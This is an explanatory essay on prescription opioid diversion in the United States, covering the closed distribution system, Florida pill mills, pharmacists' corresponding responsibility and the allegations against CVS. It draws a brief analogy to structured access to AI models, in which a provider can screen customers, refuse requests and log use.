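# Prescription opioid diversion in the United States and what it shows about controlled access to AI models

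## How was access to prescription opioids supposed to be controlled?

Opioids are drugs that relieve pain by acting on the same receptors in the nervous system as morphine. Doctors prescribe them after surgery, for cancer and for long-lasting pain, and oxycodone and hydrocodone are among the most common. They can also cause euphoria and addiction, and an overdose can stop a person's breathing. From the mid-1990s American doctors prescribed far more opioids than before, and many of the tablets went to people no doctor had meant them for. This is called diversion, the movement of a lawfully made controlled drug out of licensed channels into unauthorised use or sale.

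The best-known product of these years was OxyContin, a time-release form of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma began selling in 1996, largely for chronic pain. OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to about 6.2 million in 2002, according to the *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (Justice Department, Office of the Inspector General, 2019). Each tablet held a large amount of oxycodone for slow release, and crushing it released the whole dose at once. In the spring of 2001, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers and inspects those who handle controlled drugs, drew up a plan against OxyContin, its first against a single brand.

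The United States had been through opioid epidemics before, from patent medicines such as laudanum in the late 1800s and from heroin in the 1970s. In *The Political Economy of the Opioid Epidemic*, Cuéllar and Humphreys point out that the prescription opioid epidemic grew worse than epidemics in which the state had almost no power over supply, even though chartered companies started it with products that the federal government had approved and a regulated profession handed out. They attribute this to what they call diluted regulatory governance, in which rules exist but come late, sometimes contradict one another, and have a milder effect than one would expect given the harm.

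### One tablet, from factory to patient

The rules come from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which sorts drugs into five schedules according to their medical use and the danger of abuse and dependence. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use in the United States, such as heroin. Schedule II is for drugs that have a medical use and a high potential for abuse, including oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl. Schedules III to V have progressively lighter rules. For example, national production limits apply only to Schedules I and II, and a pharmacy may not refill a Schedule II prescription, so the patient needs a new one each time.

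Congress built the Act around a closed system of distribution, in which a controlled drug may pass only between parties registered with DEA until it reaches the patient. There were about 1.7 million registrants at the time of the inspector general's review, ranging from chemical plants to dentists. An oxycodone tablet passes between registrants in the following order.

The bulk manufacturer that makes the active ingredient needs a quota as well as a registration. Every year, after receiving an estimate of need from the Food and Drug Administration, DEA sets an aggregate production quota, the national limit on how much of each Schedule I or II substance, such as oxycodone, may be made. It then allots shares of that quota to individual manufacturers. If a different company presses the ingredient into tablets, that company needs a procurement quota before it can buy the ingredient.

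A distributor buys the finished tablets and ships them to pharmacies. DEA inspects manufacturers and distributors before it registers them, and both must report their oxycodone transactions to ARCOS, a DEA database that dates from the late 1970s. Registrants may transfer Schedule II drugs to each other only with a special DEA order form or its electronic equivalent. The distributor must also monitor its customers' orders and report suspicious ones to DEA, meaning those that are unusual in size or frequency or depart substantially from a normal pattern.

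Once the tablet reaches a pharmacy, the pharmacy can dispense it only with a prescription. The prescriber needs a state licence and a DEA registration, and under DEA regulations must issue the prescription for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. Congress left the number of tablets to medical judgement, and federal rules set no maximum. The pharmacist has a separate legal duty, called corresponding responsibility, not to fill a prescription that lacks a legitimate medical purpose, even if a doctor has signed it.

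At this end of the chain, DEA vetted applicants much less closely. The Office of the Inspector General found that DEA rarely investigated doctors, dentists or pharmacists before registering them, and all but two of its field divisions registered a pharmacy if it held a valid state licence. The agency therefore relied mostly on state boards to vet the people who decided whether a patient got opioids.

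The pharmacy keeps a record of what it dispensed and to whom. By 2017 nearly every state also collected these records in a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a database of the controlled drugs dispensed to each patient. ARCOS tracks drugs as far as the pharmacy, and the PDMP records which patients receive them. But DEA runs ARCOS and the states run the PDMPs, and some states limited or barred federal investigators' access, so no one institution could routinely follow a tablet along its whole path. The system ends once the patient has the drug. Patients need no registration and keep no records, although the law forbids them to pass the drug to anyone else.

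### How tablets got out

The DEA uses "diversion" to mean the sale or exchange of lawfully made drugs on the illegitimate market. It told the inspector general that the OxyContin trade involved fraudulent prescriptions, over-prescribing, theft and illegal sales, and doctor shopping.

Theft is the simplest of these. Thieves, who may well be employees, can take tablets from a factory, a truck or a pharmacy shelf. A registrant that discovers a loss must report it to DEA in writing within one business day. Forging a prescription takes only a prescription pad and some knowledge of how doctors write prescriptions. In 2010 DEA allowed electronic prescriptions, which make many forgeries impossible, but it did not require them. The Office of the Inspector General counted the lack of a requirement among DEA's failings.

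In doctor shopping, a patient goes from one doctor to the next until someone prescribes the drug. Each doctor may act in good faith and see nothing wrong, because the pattern only appears when someone compares the visits. A pill mill is a clinic that prescribes or dispenses large amounts of controlled drugs without a legitimate medical purpose. At a pill mill, the doctor is the source of the problem, and the paperwork can look perfect, with a registered prescriber, pharmacy and distributor.

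Opioids can also leave the closed system from a patient's home. A patient gets thirty tablets after an operation, takes eight, and gives some of the others to a cousin with a bad back, or a teenager in the house finds them. No registrant has broken a rule in either case. If no money changes hands, the case fits awkwardly into DEA's definition of diversion, which refers to a market.

Locks and vaults help only against theft. With forged prescriptions, doctor shopping and pill mills, the tablets are dispensed in the usual way, on a prescription, and the system stops them only if someone involved doubts the prescription and acts on that doubt. Leftover tablets are diverted after dispensing, when it is too late for anyone to do this, so the only control on them is what the doctor chose to prescribe.

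A good deal of harm also involved no diversion. A patient can become addicted while taking tablets as an honest doctor prescribed them, and in that case the tablets never leave the closed system.

### The deaths

The usual account divides opioid overdose deaths into three waves. The first began in the 1990s and was driven by prescription opioids. The second began in about 2010, when heroin deaths started to rise sharply. The third began in about 2013 and came from synthetic opioids, mainly illicitly made fentanyl. Opioids of all kinds killed nearly 3 in every 100,000 people in 2000 and about 15 in 2017. *Drug and Opioid-Involved Overdose Deaths*, the 2017 and 2018 edition from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts the total for 1999 to 2018 at 446,032 deaths.

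It is hard to tell from such counts how far the first wave caused the later ones. The Office of the Inspector General, citing data from the National Institute on Drug Abuse, reports that nearly 80 percent of the people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid. That is a strong link, but the figure covers only people who ended up on illicit opioids, so it does not show what share of the people who misused prescription tablets moved on to them.

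The inspector general's review also gives the wrong figures for growth in the rate of opioid overdose deaths, which it puts at 8 percent a year from 1999 to 2013 and 71 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. In the statistical brief it cites (CDC, 2018), both percentages are for synthetic opioids other than methadone, a category that includes fentanyl, its chemical relatives and tramadol. The death rate for that category rose from 0.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 1.0 in 2013 and 9.0 in 2017.

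The death rate for all opioids cannot have grown by 71 percent a year from 2013 to 2017. Growth that fast multiplies a rate by about eight and a half in four years, so for the rate to reach 15 per 100,000 in 2017, it would have had to be below 2 in 2013, lower than in 2000. The earlier edition of *Drug and Opioid-Involved Overdose Deaths*, which covers 2013 to 2017, puts the actual rise for all opioids from 2016 to 2017 at 12.0 percent. The 45 percent rise that the inspector general gives for prescription opioids over the same year is also the figure for synthetic opioids, mislabeled.

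The error matters here because the review puts the 71 percent figure next to DEA's generous production quotas, as though the quotas explained it. But the steepest growth in deaths came from a drug most of which had never been inside the closed system, so the case against the system's gatekeepers has to rest mainly on the first wave and on whatever part of the later waves grew out of it.

The rate of overdose deaths from all drugs fell from 32.6 per 100,000 in 2022 (Garnett and Miniño, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2003–2023*, 2024) to 23.1 in 2024 (CDC, *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024*, 2026). In 2024, synthetic opioids other than methadone accounted for 14.3 deaths per 100,000, natural and semisynthetic opioids, which include oxycodone and hydrocodone, for 2.3, and heroin for 0.8. A death that involved two of these categories counts in both.

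CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the latest national figures. It estimates that 69,973 people died of overdoses in 2025. Opioids were involved in 44,564 of those deaths, down from 55,296 the year before. These figures are provisional and may change, but they would put opioid deaths slightly below the 47,600 in 2017.

Comparisons of overdose deaths by type of drug over long periods need some care. Death records named the specific drug in 81 percent of overdose deaths in 2014 and in 96 percent in 2024, so part of any rise by type may be due to better testing. The codes also record only which drug was present. National totals therefore don't separate oxycodone deaths involving stolen tablets from those involving the person's own prescription, and they can't show how many deaths were due to diversion.

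### Gatekeepers

DEA could not monitor every pharmacy, so the Act relied on private parties to refuse doubtful prescriptions and orders. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman developed a theory of this kind of arrangement in *Gatekeepers* (1986), which examines liability for private parties who did not commit the misconduct but could disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. He had mainly lawyers and accountants in mind, whose clients often cannot commit fraud without them. Pharmacists and distributors can likewise disrupt diversion by refusing to fill a prescription or ship an order.

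Put simply, a gatekeeper is of use only if it can detect misconduct, can stop it and has reason to. Kraakman's own criteria, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes, answer a slightly different question, namely when the law should compel someone to keep the gate:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Private incentives to stop it are missing or inadequate.
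- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost.

The law is meant to give gatekeepers such as pharmacists a reason to block misconduct when the market does not. Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent third parties. With opioids, these are mainly patients in pain whom a nervous pharmacist turns away.

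Distributors and pharmacies lacked a private incentive to prevent diversion, because they earned money only on the tablets they sold. It was also doubtful that they could prevent it reliably. With so many registrants, a buyer refused at one pharmacy could try the next, so one careful pharmacist might lose a customer without preventing much diversion. How hard diversion was to detect depended on the gatekeeper's place in the supply chain. A doctor can examine the patient, a pharmacist sees the customer and the prescription, and a distributor sees little more than a pharmacy's orders.

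Kraakman also distinguished several gatekeeping roles, which Zittrain summarises as whistleblower, bouncer and chaperone. Whistleblowers alert the authorities, bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones know their clients well enough to watch and influence what they do. The closed system required something like all three, with distributors reporting suspicious orders, pharmacists refusing some prescriptions and doctors following patients over months. Later writers have extended the idea to individuals. In *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, Hu (2021) proposes that ordinary people who hold personal data should have a legal duty to help prevent its misuse when the harm is serious and they can detect and prevent it without unreasonable burden. By that reasoning, a patient with leftover pills would also be a gatekeeper.

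Some AI companies now hold a comparable position through structured access, which means letting people use an AI model through a service that its provider controls, without giving them the model's files. The provider can then check who its customers are, refuse requests and keep a log of use, none of which it can do once anyone is free to download the files. Opioids and AI models are both useful and dangerous, and both reach people through private parties that earn money by supplying them. Cuéllar and Humphreys treat opioids as one instance of a wider class of "dual-use" products, whose use is lawful or unlawful depending on the circumstances. Misuse may be easier to detect with a hosted model than it was at the pharmacy counter, because every request passes through machines that the provider or its partner controls, whereas a pharmacist loses sight of the tablet when the customer leaves.

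## How did pill mills get past the medical licence?

Every later gatekeeper relies on the doctor's judgement. A pharmacist or distributor who doubts that a prescription has a medical purpose has to dispute a medical opinion about a patient they haven't examined. In the late 2000s, many clinics in Florida made money by exploiting this reliance.

### The business

Until 2010, an investor who was not a doctor could open a pain clinic in Florida by renting an office and hiring a doctor with a valid DEA registration. The emergency physicians' magazine ACEP Now reports that a 2010 law required clinics to register with the state and be owned by doctors.

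Customers usually paid cash. Much of Florida's oxycodone dispensing took place in cash-only clinics that rarely followed standard medical practice, according to Medical Xpress (2015). Cash kept out insurers, who would have had a record of the claims and might have questioned them. Examinations took minutes, since a clinic that charges by the visit earns more when visits are shorter. The customer described a bad back, perhaps showed a scan, and left with oxycodone and often with alprazolam, a sedative that makes an opioid overdose more dangerous. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) reports that Florida's medical examiners attributed 1,516 deaths to oxycodone in 2010, and attributed 627 of those to alprazolam as well.

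Many clinics then sold the tablets themselves, because Florida let doctors dispense Schedule II drugs from their offices until July 2011. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that providers have a stronger profit motive when they both prescribe and dispense. Clinics that did not dispense could steer customers to a cooperating pharmacy in return for kickbacks.

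Some customers were addicted and took the tablets themselves. Others came to resell them, and many drove in from Kentucky, Tennessee and other states, where oxycodone was harder to get. Dealers also recruited people to pose as patients. The dealer paid for the trip, the visit and the tablets, and got most of the tablets in return.

The economist Molly Schnell has estimated what a prescription was worth to a reseller. Schnell (2017), in *Physician Behavior in the Presence of a Secondary Market*, took anonymous reports of street prices from a website and converted them to a price per morphine milligram equivalent, a unit that puts opioids of different strength on one scale. In ten large urban areas in 2014 the average was $0.88. An average prescription covered 21 days at three pills a day, and the typical resold pill contained 10 units:

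21 × 3 × 10 × $0.88 ≈ $554

A doctor received about $129 on average for an office visit. A pill mill could write far larger prescriptions, and if the price per unit stayed the same, 180 oxycodone tablets of 30 milligrams each would sell for about $7,100.

*The "Pill Mills"* (Singer, 2018) cites a federal estimate that OxyContin sold for $50 to $100 on the street in 2011, compared with roughly $6 at a pharmacy. Singer, a critic of opioid restrictions, blames pill mills on drug prohibition combined with payment by insurers. Prohibition explains the price gap, but insurance is a weaker explanation for clinics that took only cash.

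### Why the sale looked lawful

A pharmacist can expose a forged prescription by calling the doctor, but this check didn't catch pill mills, because the doctor was real, held a valid registration and confirmed the prescription. The pharmacy's distributor saw an order from a registered pharmacy, backed by prescriptions from a registered doctor.

Clinics that dispensed on site bypassed the pharmacist as well. The doctor ordered oxycodone directly from a distributor, as the registration allowed, then prescribed it and handed it to the patient. Corresponding responsibility depends on a second professional checking the prescription, and these clinics had none. Johnson and colleagues report that in 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices were in Florida. A ranking by purchases puts the number at 90.

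The licence itself was a weak check on such doctors. It certifies that someone trained as a physician and has not lost the right to practise, but it gives little information about what that person does in the clinic. No prescribed quantity was unlawful in itself, so investigators had to show that a prescription had no medical purpose, usually by sending in undercover patients or having other doctors review the files.

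### Corrupt, deceived and persuaded doctors

Pill mill doctors sold prescriptions. Other doctors diverted drugs without knowing it, because patients lied to them. No blood test can confirm that a patient is in pain. Schnell observes that the usual imbalance of knowledge in medicine is reversed here, because although the doctor knows more about treatments for pain, only the patient knows whether he or she means to take the tablets or sell them. Some doctors preferred not to find out. Cuéllar and Humphreys argue that the law left room for this wilful blindness and so limited doctors' exposure to regulators and prosecutors.

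Many more doctors overprescribed in good faith, and Purdue aimed its promotion of OxyContin at them. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, Purdue Pharma's affiliate, pleaded guilty to a felony charge of misbranding the drug. It admitted that supervisors and employees, intending to defraud or mislead, had marketed OxyContin to doctors as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and the penalties came to about $634 million. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General incorrectly describes the company's charge as a misdemeanour too.

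The plea came more than a decade after the launch. Before then, in 2001, the Food and Drug Administration got Purdue to strengthen the label's warnings and retrain its sales staff. Over the next two years, Purdue disciplined at least ten employees for using unapproved promotional material. But in 1998 the medical boards' national federation had rewritten its model policy to encourage opioids for pain unrelated to cancer, so a doctor who prescribed more of them was following the advice of the profession's licensing bodies.

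Sales staff call on doctors who already prescribe a lot, so it is hard to tell how many of the extra prescriptions marketing caused. The best data are from after the boom. *Pharmaceutical opioid marketing and physician prescribing behavior* (2021) links prescriptions under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to records of companies' payments to doctors from 2014 to 2017. More marketing visits, and more expensive ones, led doctors to prescribe more patented opioids. Promotion of versions that are harder to abuse accounted for most of the effect, so the result may not apply to the campaign of the 1990s.

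### How much of the harm ran through pill mills?

The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks Americans who misused a prescription opioid where they got the most recent one. Nearly 30 percent had bought it illegally, according to Schnell, who thinks the true share is higher because some people will have reported a purchase as a gift. More than a third of frequent misusers said they got their latest supply free.

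These answers identify only the last person to hand over the tablets, so tablets from a cousin may have started at a pill mill, and a physician named as the source may have been honest. Darius Rastegar, a physician who reviewed research on Florida's laws, nevertheless concludes in *Prescription Monitoring Program and "Pill Mill" Laws Have Had Modest Effects* that pill mills were a minor source of the prescription opioids fuelling the epidemic, and that people who divert these drugs usually have a single prescriber.

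National prescribing figures partly support him. The 303,588 physicians in Schnell's data wrote about 168 million opioid prescriptions in 2014, an average of 46 a month each. Primary care doctors wrote half of them. The busiest prescriber wrote 4,982 a month, or more than 160 a day. But even a hundred doctors prescribing at that rate would have written only about 6 million prescriptions a year, less than 4 percent of the total.

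That calculation understates the role of pill mills. It counts prescriptions without regard to the number or strength of the tablets, and it covers only retail pharmacies, so it omits drugs that clinics sold directly. It is also for 2014, after Florida had closed its worst clinics. Pill mills therefore probably account for a small share of American opioid prescriptions but a much larger share of the oxycodone sold on the street around 2010, especially in Florida and the states its customers came from. Their share of the deaths lies somewhere between those two shares, but the survey data are not enough to determine where.

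### Prescribing when patients can resell

Patients can resell a bottle of oxycodone, unlike most medical services. Schnell built a model of how the possibility of resale affects doctors' decisions.

Patients in the model differ in how much pain they have and how much they like opioids. They can look for a doctor who will prescribe opioids, or buy them on the street at a higher price. A patient with a prescription can take the drug or sell it. Doctors differ in the fee they earn per visit and in their altruism, meaning the weight they give to health effects relative to income. Each doctor has a pain threshold and will not prescribe to patients whose pain is below it.

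In simplified form, a doctor prescribes whenever

R + b × H > 0

where R is the fee, b is the doctor's altruism and H is the expected effect on health. Without resale, H depends only on the patient's own pain, and it is negative when the pain is slight. With resale, the doctor must allow for the chance that the tablets will end up with someone they will harm. H falls, and a doctor who cares about it becomes stricter. If b is zero, H drops out of the calculation and the doctor prescribes to anyone who pays. A pill mill corresponds to this case. Because patients can search, those whom strict doctors turn away go to lenient ones, and resale widens the gap between the two.

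To estimate b, Schnell used Purdue's replacement of OxyContin in August 2010 with a version that was harder to crush. A doctor worried about abuse had a reason to prescribe more of the new version, while a doctor who gave customers what they wanted would switch them to something else. She compared OxyContin's share of each doctor's opioid prescriptions in autumn 2010 with its share a year earlier and just before the change. She classed doctors as low in altruism if the share fell on both comparisons and high if it rose on both. In 2014 the low group wrote about 90 opioid prescriptions a month and the high group 67. Areas with a larger share of low-altruism doctors had more drug deaths, even after she controlled for the number of prescriptions, income, age and race.

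This measure doesn't necessarily show altruism. A doctor may have moved patients off the new tablet because they disliked it or because a colleague advised it. Schnell also could not classify two thirds of the doctors, because they had not prescribed OxyContin in the relevant months.

Schnell's estimates imply that doctors prescribed at least 20 percent too many opioids. The illegal market did net harm of at least $15 billion a year, since it moved tablets from people in pain to people who misused them. But without that market, doctors would have prescribed 13 percent more in 2014, because fear of diversion held them back. Stopping resale alone would therefore lead doctors to prescribe more, and the largest gain comes from also cutting unnecessary prescriptions. These figures come from the 2017 draft. Schnell (2026) has since released a replication package for the paper, and the final estimates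 may differ.

### The Florida crackdown

Florida required pain clinics to register by January 2010 and tightened the rules that October. In February 2010 the DEA and Florida police agencies began a joint investigation of clinics, Operation Pill Nation. A year later they raided clinics across the state, arrested many people and seized assets. In July 2011 the legislature banned doctors from dispensing Schedule II and III drugs from their offices, and in September pharmacies began reporting to a new state prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP).

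The clinics' trade collapsed. In 2010, 98 of the 100 doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices nationwide were in Florida. That number fell to 13 in 2012 and none in 2013. Florida reported that about 250 clinics had closed by 2013, while Schnell, citing the economist Angélica Meinhofer, puts the number at nearly 600.

In a CDC study, Johnson and colleagues compared deaths before and after the crackdown, using medical examiners' reports of which drugs caused each death. Oxycodone deaths fell from 1,516 in 2010 to 735 in 2012, and the rate fell by 52.1 percent. Deaths from all prescription opioids fell less, by 668, partly because morphine and hydromorphone deaths rose. Heroin deaths rose from 48 to 108. The researchers had no comparison state, so they could not separate the effect of the crackdown from the effects of the new OxyContin tablet or growing public alarm. However,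 most of the decline came more than a year after the new tablet was introduced.

In *Opioid overdose deaths and Florida's crackdown on pill mills*, Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues (2016) added a comparison with North Carolina, which had a similar trend in death rates but had passed no new restrictions on pill mills. They estimated how many Floridians would have died if Florida's trend had changed only as much as North Carolina's. By that measure, the crackdown prevented 1,029 deaths from prescription opioid overdoses over 34 months. In 2012 the death rate was 3.0 per 100,000 below the expected level. CDC's simple comparison showed a fall of 3.7 per 100,000 between 2010 and 2012, so the two studies agree fairly well.

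Both could still be wrong about the cause. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* notes that opioid shipments fell at about the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. This suggests that something besides Florida's laws contributed to the decline. If people in North Carolina had been taking tablets from Florida clinics, however, the closures would have saved lives there too and made Florida's improvement look smaller by comparison.

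The effect on prescribing looks tiny next to these results. *Effect of Florida's Prescription Drug Monitoring Program and Pill Mill Laws* (Rutkow, Chang and colleagues, 2015) compared Florida with Georgia from July 2010 to September 2012. A year after the laws took effect, opioid prescriptions were 1.4 percent lower than expected and total opioid volume was 2.5 percent lower. Only the heaviest prescribers and the heaviest users cut back, and many of those prescribers still prescribed at high rates, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

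Much of the difference comes from what each group counted. Rutkow and colleagues used sales at retail pharmacies, so they missed tablets that clinics sold on site. They also followed a fixed set of prescribers, pharmacies and patients throughout, and a doctor whom police put out of business would tend to drop out of it. Their baseline began after the investigations had started. Their result is a reasonable estimate of how the laws changed ordinary prescribing, but it leaves out most of the raids' effect. Deaths also don't have to fall in proportion to prescriptions. If a few clinics supply the people most likely to overdose, closing them can save many lives while barely changing the state's total prescriptions.

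Meinhofer (2016), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the street price of oxycodone in Florida rose by 238 percent between 2008 and 2012 while supply fell by 59 percent. A drop in demand alone should have lowered the price, so the rise points to a shortage, although the disappearance of crushable OxyContin may have contributed to it. In CDC's data, retail oxycodone prescriptions fell by only 24 percent from 2010 to 2012, which also suggests that much of the lost supply had never passed through an ordinary pharmacy.

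In *Effect of State Policy Changes in Florida on Opioid-Related Overdoses*, Guy and Zhang (2020) use hospital records up to 2015 to estimate that the policies prevented 13,532 hospital stays and emergency visits for prescription opioid overdoses in four years, with an uncertainty range of about 8,200 to 18,800. They credit mainly the clinic laws, because Florida did not require doctors to check the PDMP at the time. They found no significant effect on heroin overdoses, though opioid deaths in Florida rose again from 2014 as fentanyl spread.

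### What prosecutors must prove

The crackdown relied partly on criminal cases, which depend on what the doctor was thinking. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute a controlled drug "knowingly or intentionally", except as authorised. Courts disagreed about whether a doctor could be convicted if they sincerely but wrongly believed that a prescription had a legitimate medical purpose and was therefore authorised.

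In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled on the appeals of two convicted doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn. It held that once a defendant produces evidence of authority to prescribe, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. The Court rejected the government's proposal for a lower standard, under which jurors would compare the doctor with a hypothetical reasonable one. But it added that prosecutors may prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, and that the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed belief is, the more readily a jury may reject it.

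The decision therefore protects the deceived or careless doctor more than the owner of a pill mill. Cash fees, two-minute visits and identical prescriptions for a carload of strangers are good evidence of what a doctor knew. The hard cases involve specialists who have real patients and records but prescribe very high doses.

When the cases went back to the appeals courts in 2023, one court threw out all of Kahn's convictions and ordered a new trial. The other set aside Ruan's convictions for unlawful distribution but let the rest stand, including those for conspiracy. *Ruan* governs only criminal liability under this statute, so a state board can still revoke a doctor's licence, and the DEA can still revoke a registration, without proving that the doctor knew the prescriptions were unlawful.

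## Why did pharmacists fill prescriptions they had reason to doubt?

After Florida banned dispensing from doctors' offices, customers of the remaining pain clinics had to take their prescriptions to a pharmacy. Most of the country had always worked this way, and pill mills there had still found pharmacies to fill their prescriptions.

### The duty and the red flags

A federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04, sets out the pharmacist's duty. It makes the prescriber responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, but adds that "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist who fills the prescription" (eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*). A document that a doctor issues outside the usual course of treatment or research is not legally a prescription. Anyone who knowingly fills such a document is subject to penalties, as is the person who issued it, according to guidance in a pharmacy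 board packet from Wisconsin's licensing department, DSPS.

The hard word is "knowingly", since customers rarely announce that they plan to sell their tablets. DEA and the profession therefore look to red flags, warning signs that a pharmacist must investigate and resolve before dispensing. The passage on corresponding responsibility doesn't list any. The Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024), filed against CVS, the country's largest pharmacy chain, gives a list that overlaps heavily with CVS's own training materials:

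- **Distance.** The patient, the doctor and the pharmacy are far apart, although there are doctors and pharmacies closer to home.
- **Cash.** The customer pays cash for the opioid despite having insurance.
- **Combinations.** The doctor prescribes an opioid with drugs that strengthen its euphoric effect. The best known is the "trinity" of an opioid, a benzodiazepine such as alprazolam, and a muscle relaxant.
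- **Identical prescriptions.** One doctor keeps prescribing the same drug in the same quantity and dose, as though every patient had the same illness.
- **Early or overlapping supplies.** The customer wants more before the last bottle should have run out, or is using several doctors or pharmacies.

To resolve a red flag, a pharmacist can look at the patient's earlier purchases, check the diagnosis, consult the state's prescription drug monitoring program and call the doctor. In August 2015, CVS trained pharmacists to refuse a prescription if a red flag remained unresolved.

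### A doubtful prescription

Suppose a 34-year-old man comes into a pharmacy in Orlando on a Friday evening in 2012. His driver's license has a Kentucky address, and his three prescriptions come from a pain clinic in Fort Lauderdale, about 200 miles south. They are for 180 oxycodone tablets of 30 milligrams each, a month's supply of alprazolam, and a muscle relaxant. He offers to pay cash. Two other customers have brought in identical prescriptions from the same doctor that afternoon.

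The pharmacist can work out the dose. Oxycodone is about one and a half times as strong as morphine, so six tablets a day come to

6 × 30 × 1.5 = 270 morphine milligram equivalents a day.

Federal guidelines have since advised doctors to pause and reassess before raising a patient's dose to 50 morphine milligram equivalents a day. The pharmacist can also confirm that the doctor has a valid licence and DEA registration, and can search Florida's prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). If the search finds nothing, the man may have bought no opioids lately, or he may have bought them in another state.

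The pharmacist probably can't call the clinic until Monday, and if it is a pill mill, it would confirm the prescription anyway. The pharmacist can't find out whether anyone examined the man's back, whether it hurts, or whether he will take the tablets or sell them.

Each sign could have an innocent explanation. Uninsured people pay cash, long-term patients may need high doses, and a pain specialist will often prescribe the same drugs. But it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all the signs at once, with two strangers carrying identical prescriptions, so the pharmacist should refuse. The decision would be much harder if the man lived an hour away, came alone and had no prescription for a muscle relaxant.

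### The risks of refusing

A pharmacist who fills a doubtful prescription may face action by the DEA or the state board, but refusing a genuine patient may leave that patient in pain or withdrawal over the weekend. The patient can also complain to the board or sue. A doctor may sue a pharmacist who tells customers that the doctor's clinic is a pill mill. Walmart cited this dilemma in October 2020, when it sued the federal government and asked a court to define pharmacists' duties. The courts dismissed the suit without defining them.

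CVS has made similar objections. In 2024 it said that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice" (KSAT, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). It also pointed out that the government itself had licensed the prescribers (LeBlanc, *DOJ files complaint against CVS for filling 'unlawful' prescriptions of opioids*, 2024). These objections are reasonable in borderline cases, but less persuasive when a chain's own pharmacists had identified a doctor as running a pill mill. The federal complaints against CVS and Walmart both include such doctors.

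### Did it matter who owned the pharmacy?

Refusing a prescription also costs the pharmacy a sale, and a pharmacist who owns the store feels that loss more directly than one who works for a chain. *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic* (Janssen and Zhang, 2023) uses pharmacies' opioid orders from 2006 to 2012 to compare independent pharmacies with chain pharmacies in the same ZIP code. The independents dispensed 39.1 percent more opioids and 60.5 percent more OxyContin.

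Independents might have had sicker customers than chains, so Janssen and Zhang also followed pharmacies that changed hands. They found that opioid dispensing fell after an independent became part of a chain. This comparison holds the location fixed, although some customers may leave when the owner changes.

Janssen and Zhang then used the same event as Schnell, the 2010 release of a new OxyContin tablet that deterred people who misused the drug but not patients in pain. If the gap in dispensing between independent and chain pharmacies narrowed after the switch, the lost part must have come from nonmedical demand. They attribute at least one third of the OxyContin gap to that demand. For every 100 units of OxyContin a chain pharmacy dispensed, an independent dispensed about 160, and at least 20 of the extra 60 went to nonmedical demand.

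That figure covers only the difference between chains and independents. If both filled prescriptions for people who resold the tablets, the shared amount cancels out, so the study does not show that chains were careful. The other two thirds of the gap may include patients whom chains wrongly turned away, as well as misuse that the new tablet did not deter. Janssen and Zhang also note in their online appendix that the federal data misclassify some small chains as independents.

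Janssen and Zhang conclude that competitive pressure and pharmacists' ownership of the store drive the difference. An owner keeps the profit from each sale and, with a competitor across the street, may permanently lose a customer by refusing to fill a prescription. *Supply-Side Opioid Restrictions and the Retail Pharmacy Market* provides consistent evidence from business records from 2000 to 2018, which show that state laws against pill mills reduced pharmacies' sales and employment. The losses were largest for standalone pharmacies and in highly competitive areas, while pharmacies just across the border in states without such a law gained business.

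### Speed targets at the chains

A pharmacist who works for a chain has less to gain from any one sale, but the employer can create other incentives. The Justice Department alleged in detail how CVS had done so. CVS settled, so the allegations never went to trial.

According to the complaint, CVS's headquarters set each store's staffing by how long a sample of pharmacists took to do their tasks, without checking whether those pharmacists were meeting their legal duties. Stores that filled fewer prescriptions than expected lost staff hours, which left the remaining staff with even less time. Bonuses depended partly on the number of prescriptions filled. After 2012 CVS nominally left controlled drugs out of that count, but checking an oxycodone prescription still left a pharmacist less time to fill the prescriptions that counted.

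CVS's software added to the pressure. A prescription that a customer wanted within fifteen minutes turned yellow on the screen as the deadline approached and red once it passed. CVS evaluated staff on how well they avoided the red alerts. One district leader admitted that pharmacists recorded calls to doctors that they had never made. A supervisor acknowledged that most pharmacists were not checking the PDMP.

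The government also alleged that CVS made it hard for pharmacists to learn of each other's suspicions. The company had no way to alert its other stores when a pharmacist refused a prescription. In 2017 an Indiana pharmacist told headquarters about a man who collected his mother's morphine and left traces of crushed tablets in the store's bathroom. The pharmacist stopped filling the prescriptions, and the family switched to another CVS. The company also forbade stores to keep lists of blocked prescribers, and when it took over Target's pharmacies it dropped the blocks Target had put in place.

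The ban on lists had some justification, because a blanket refusal also affects a doctor's genuine patients and corresponding responsibility applies to each prescription separately. But CVS could have shared warnings without making refusal automatic. In 2015 and 2016 it tested a system for recording refusals, then cancelled it even though most participating pharmacists found it valuable.

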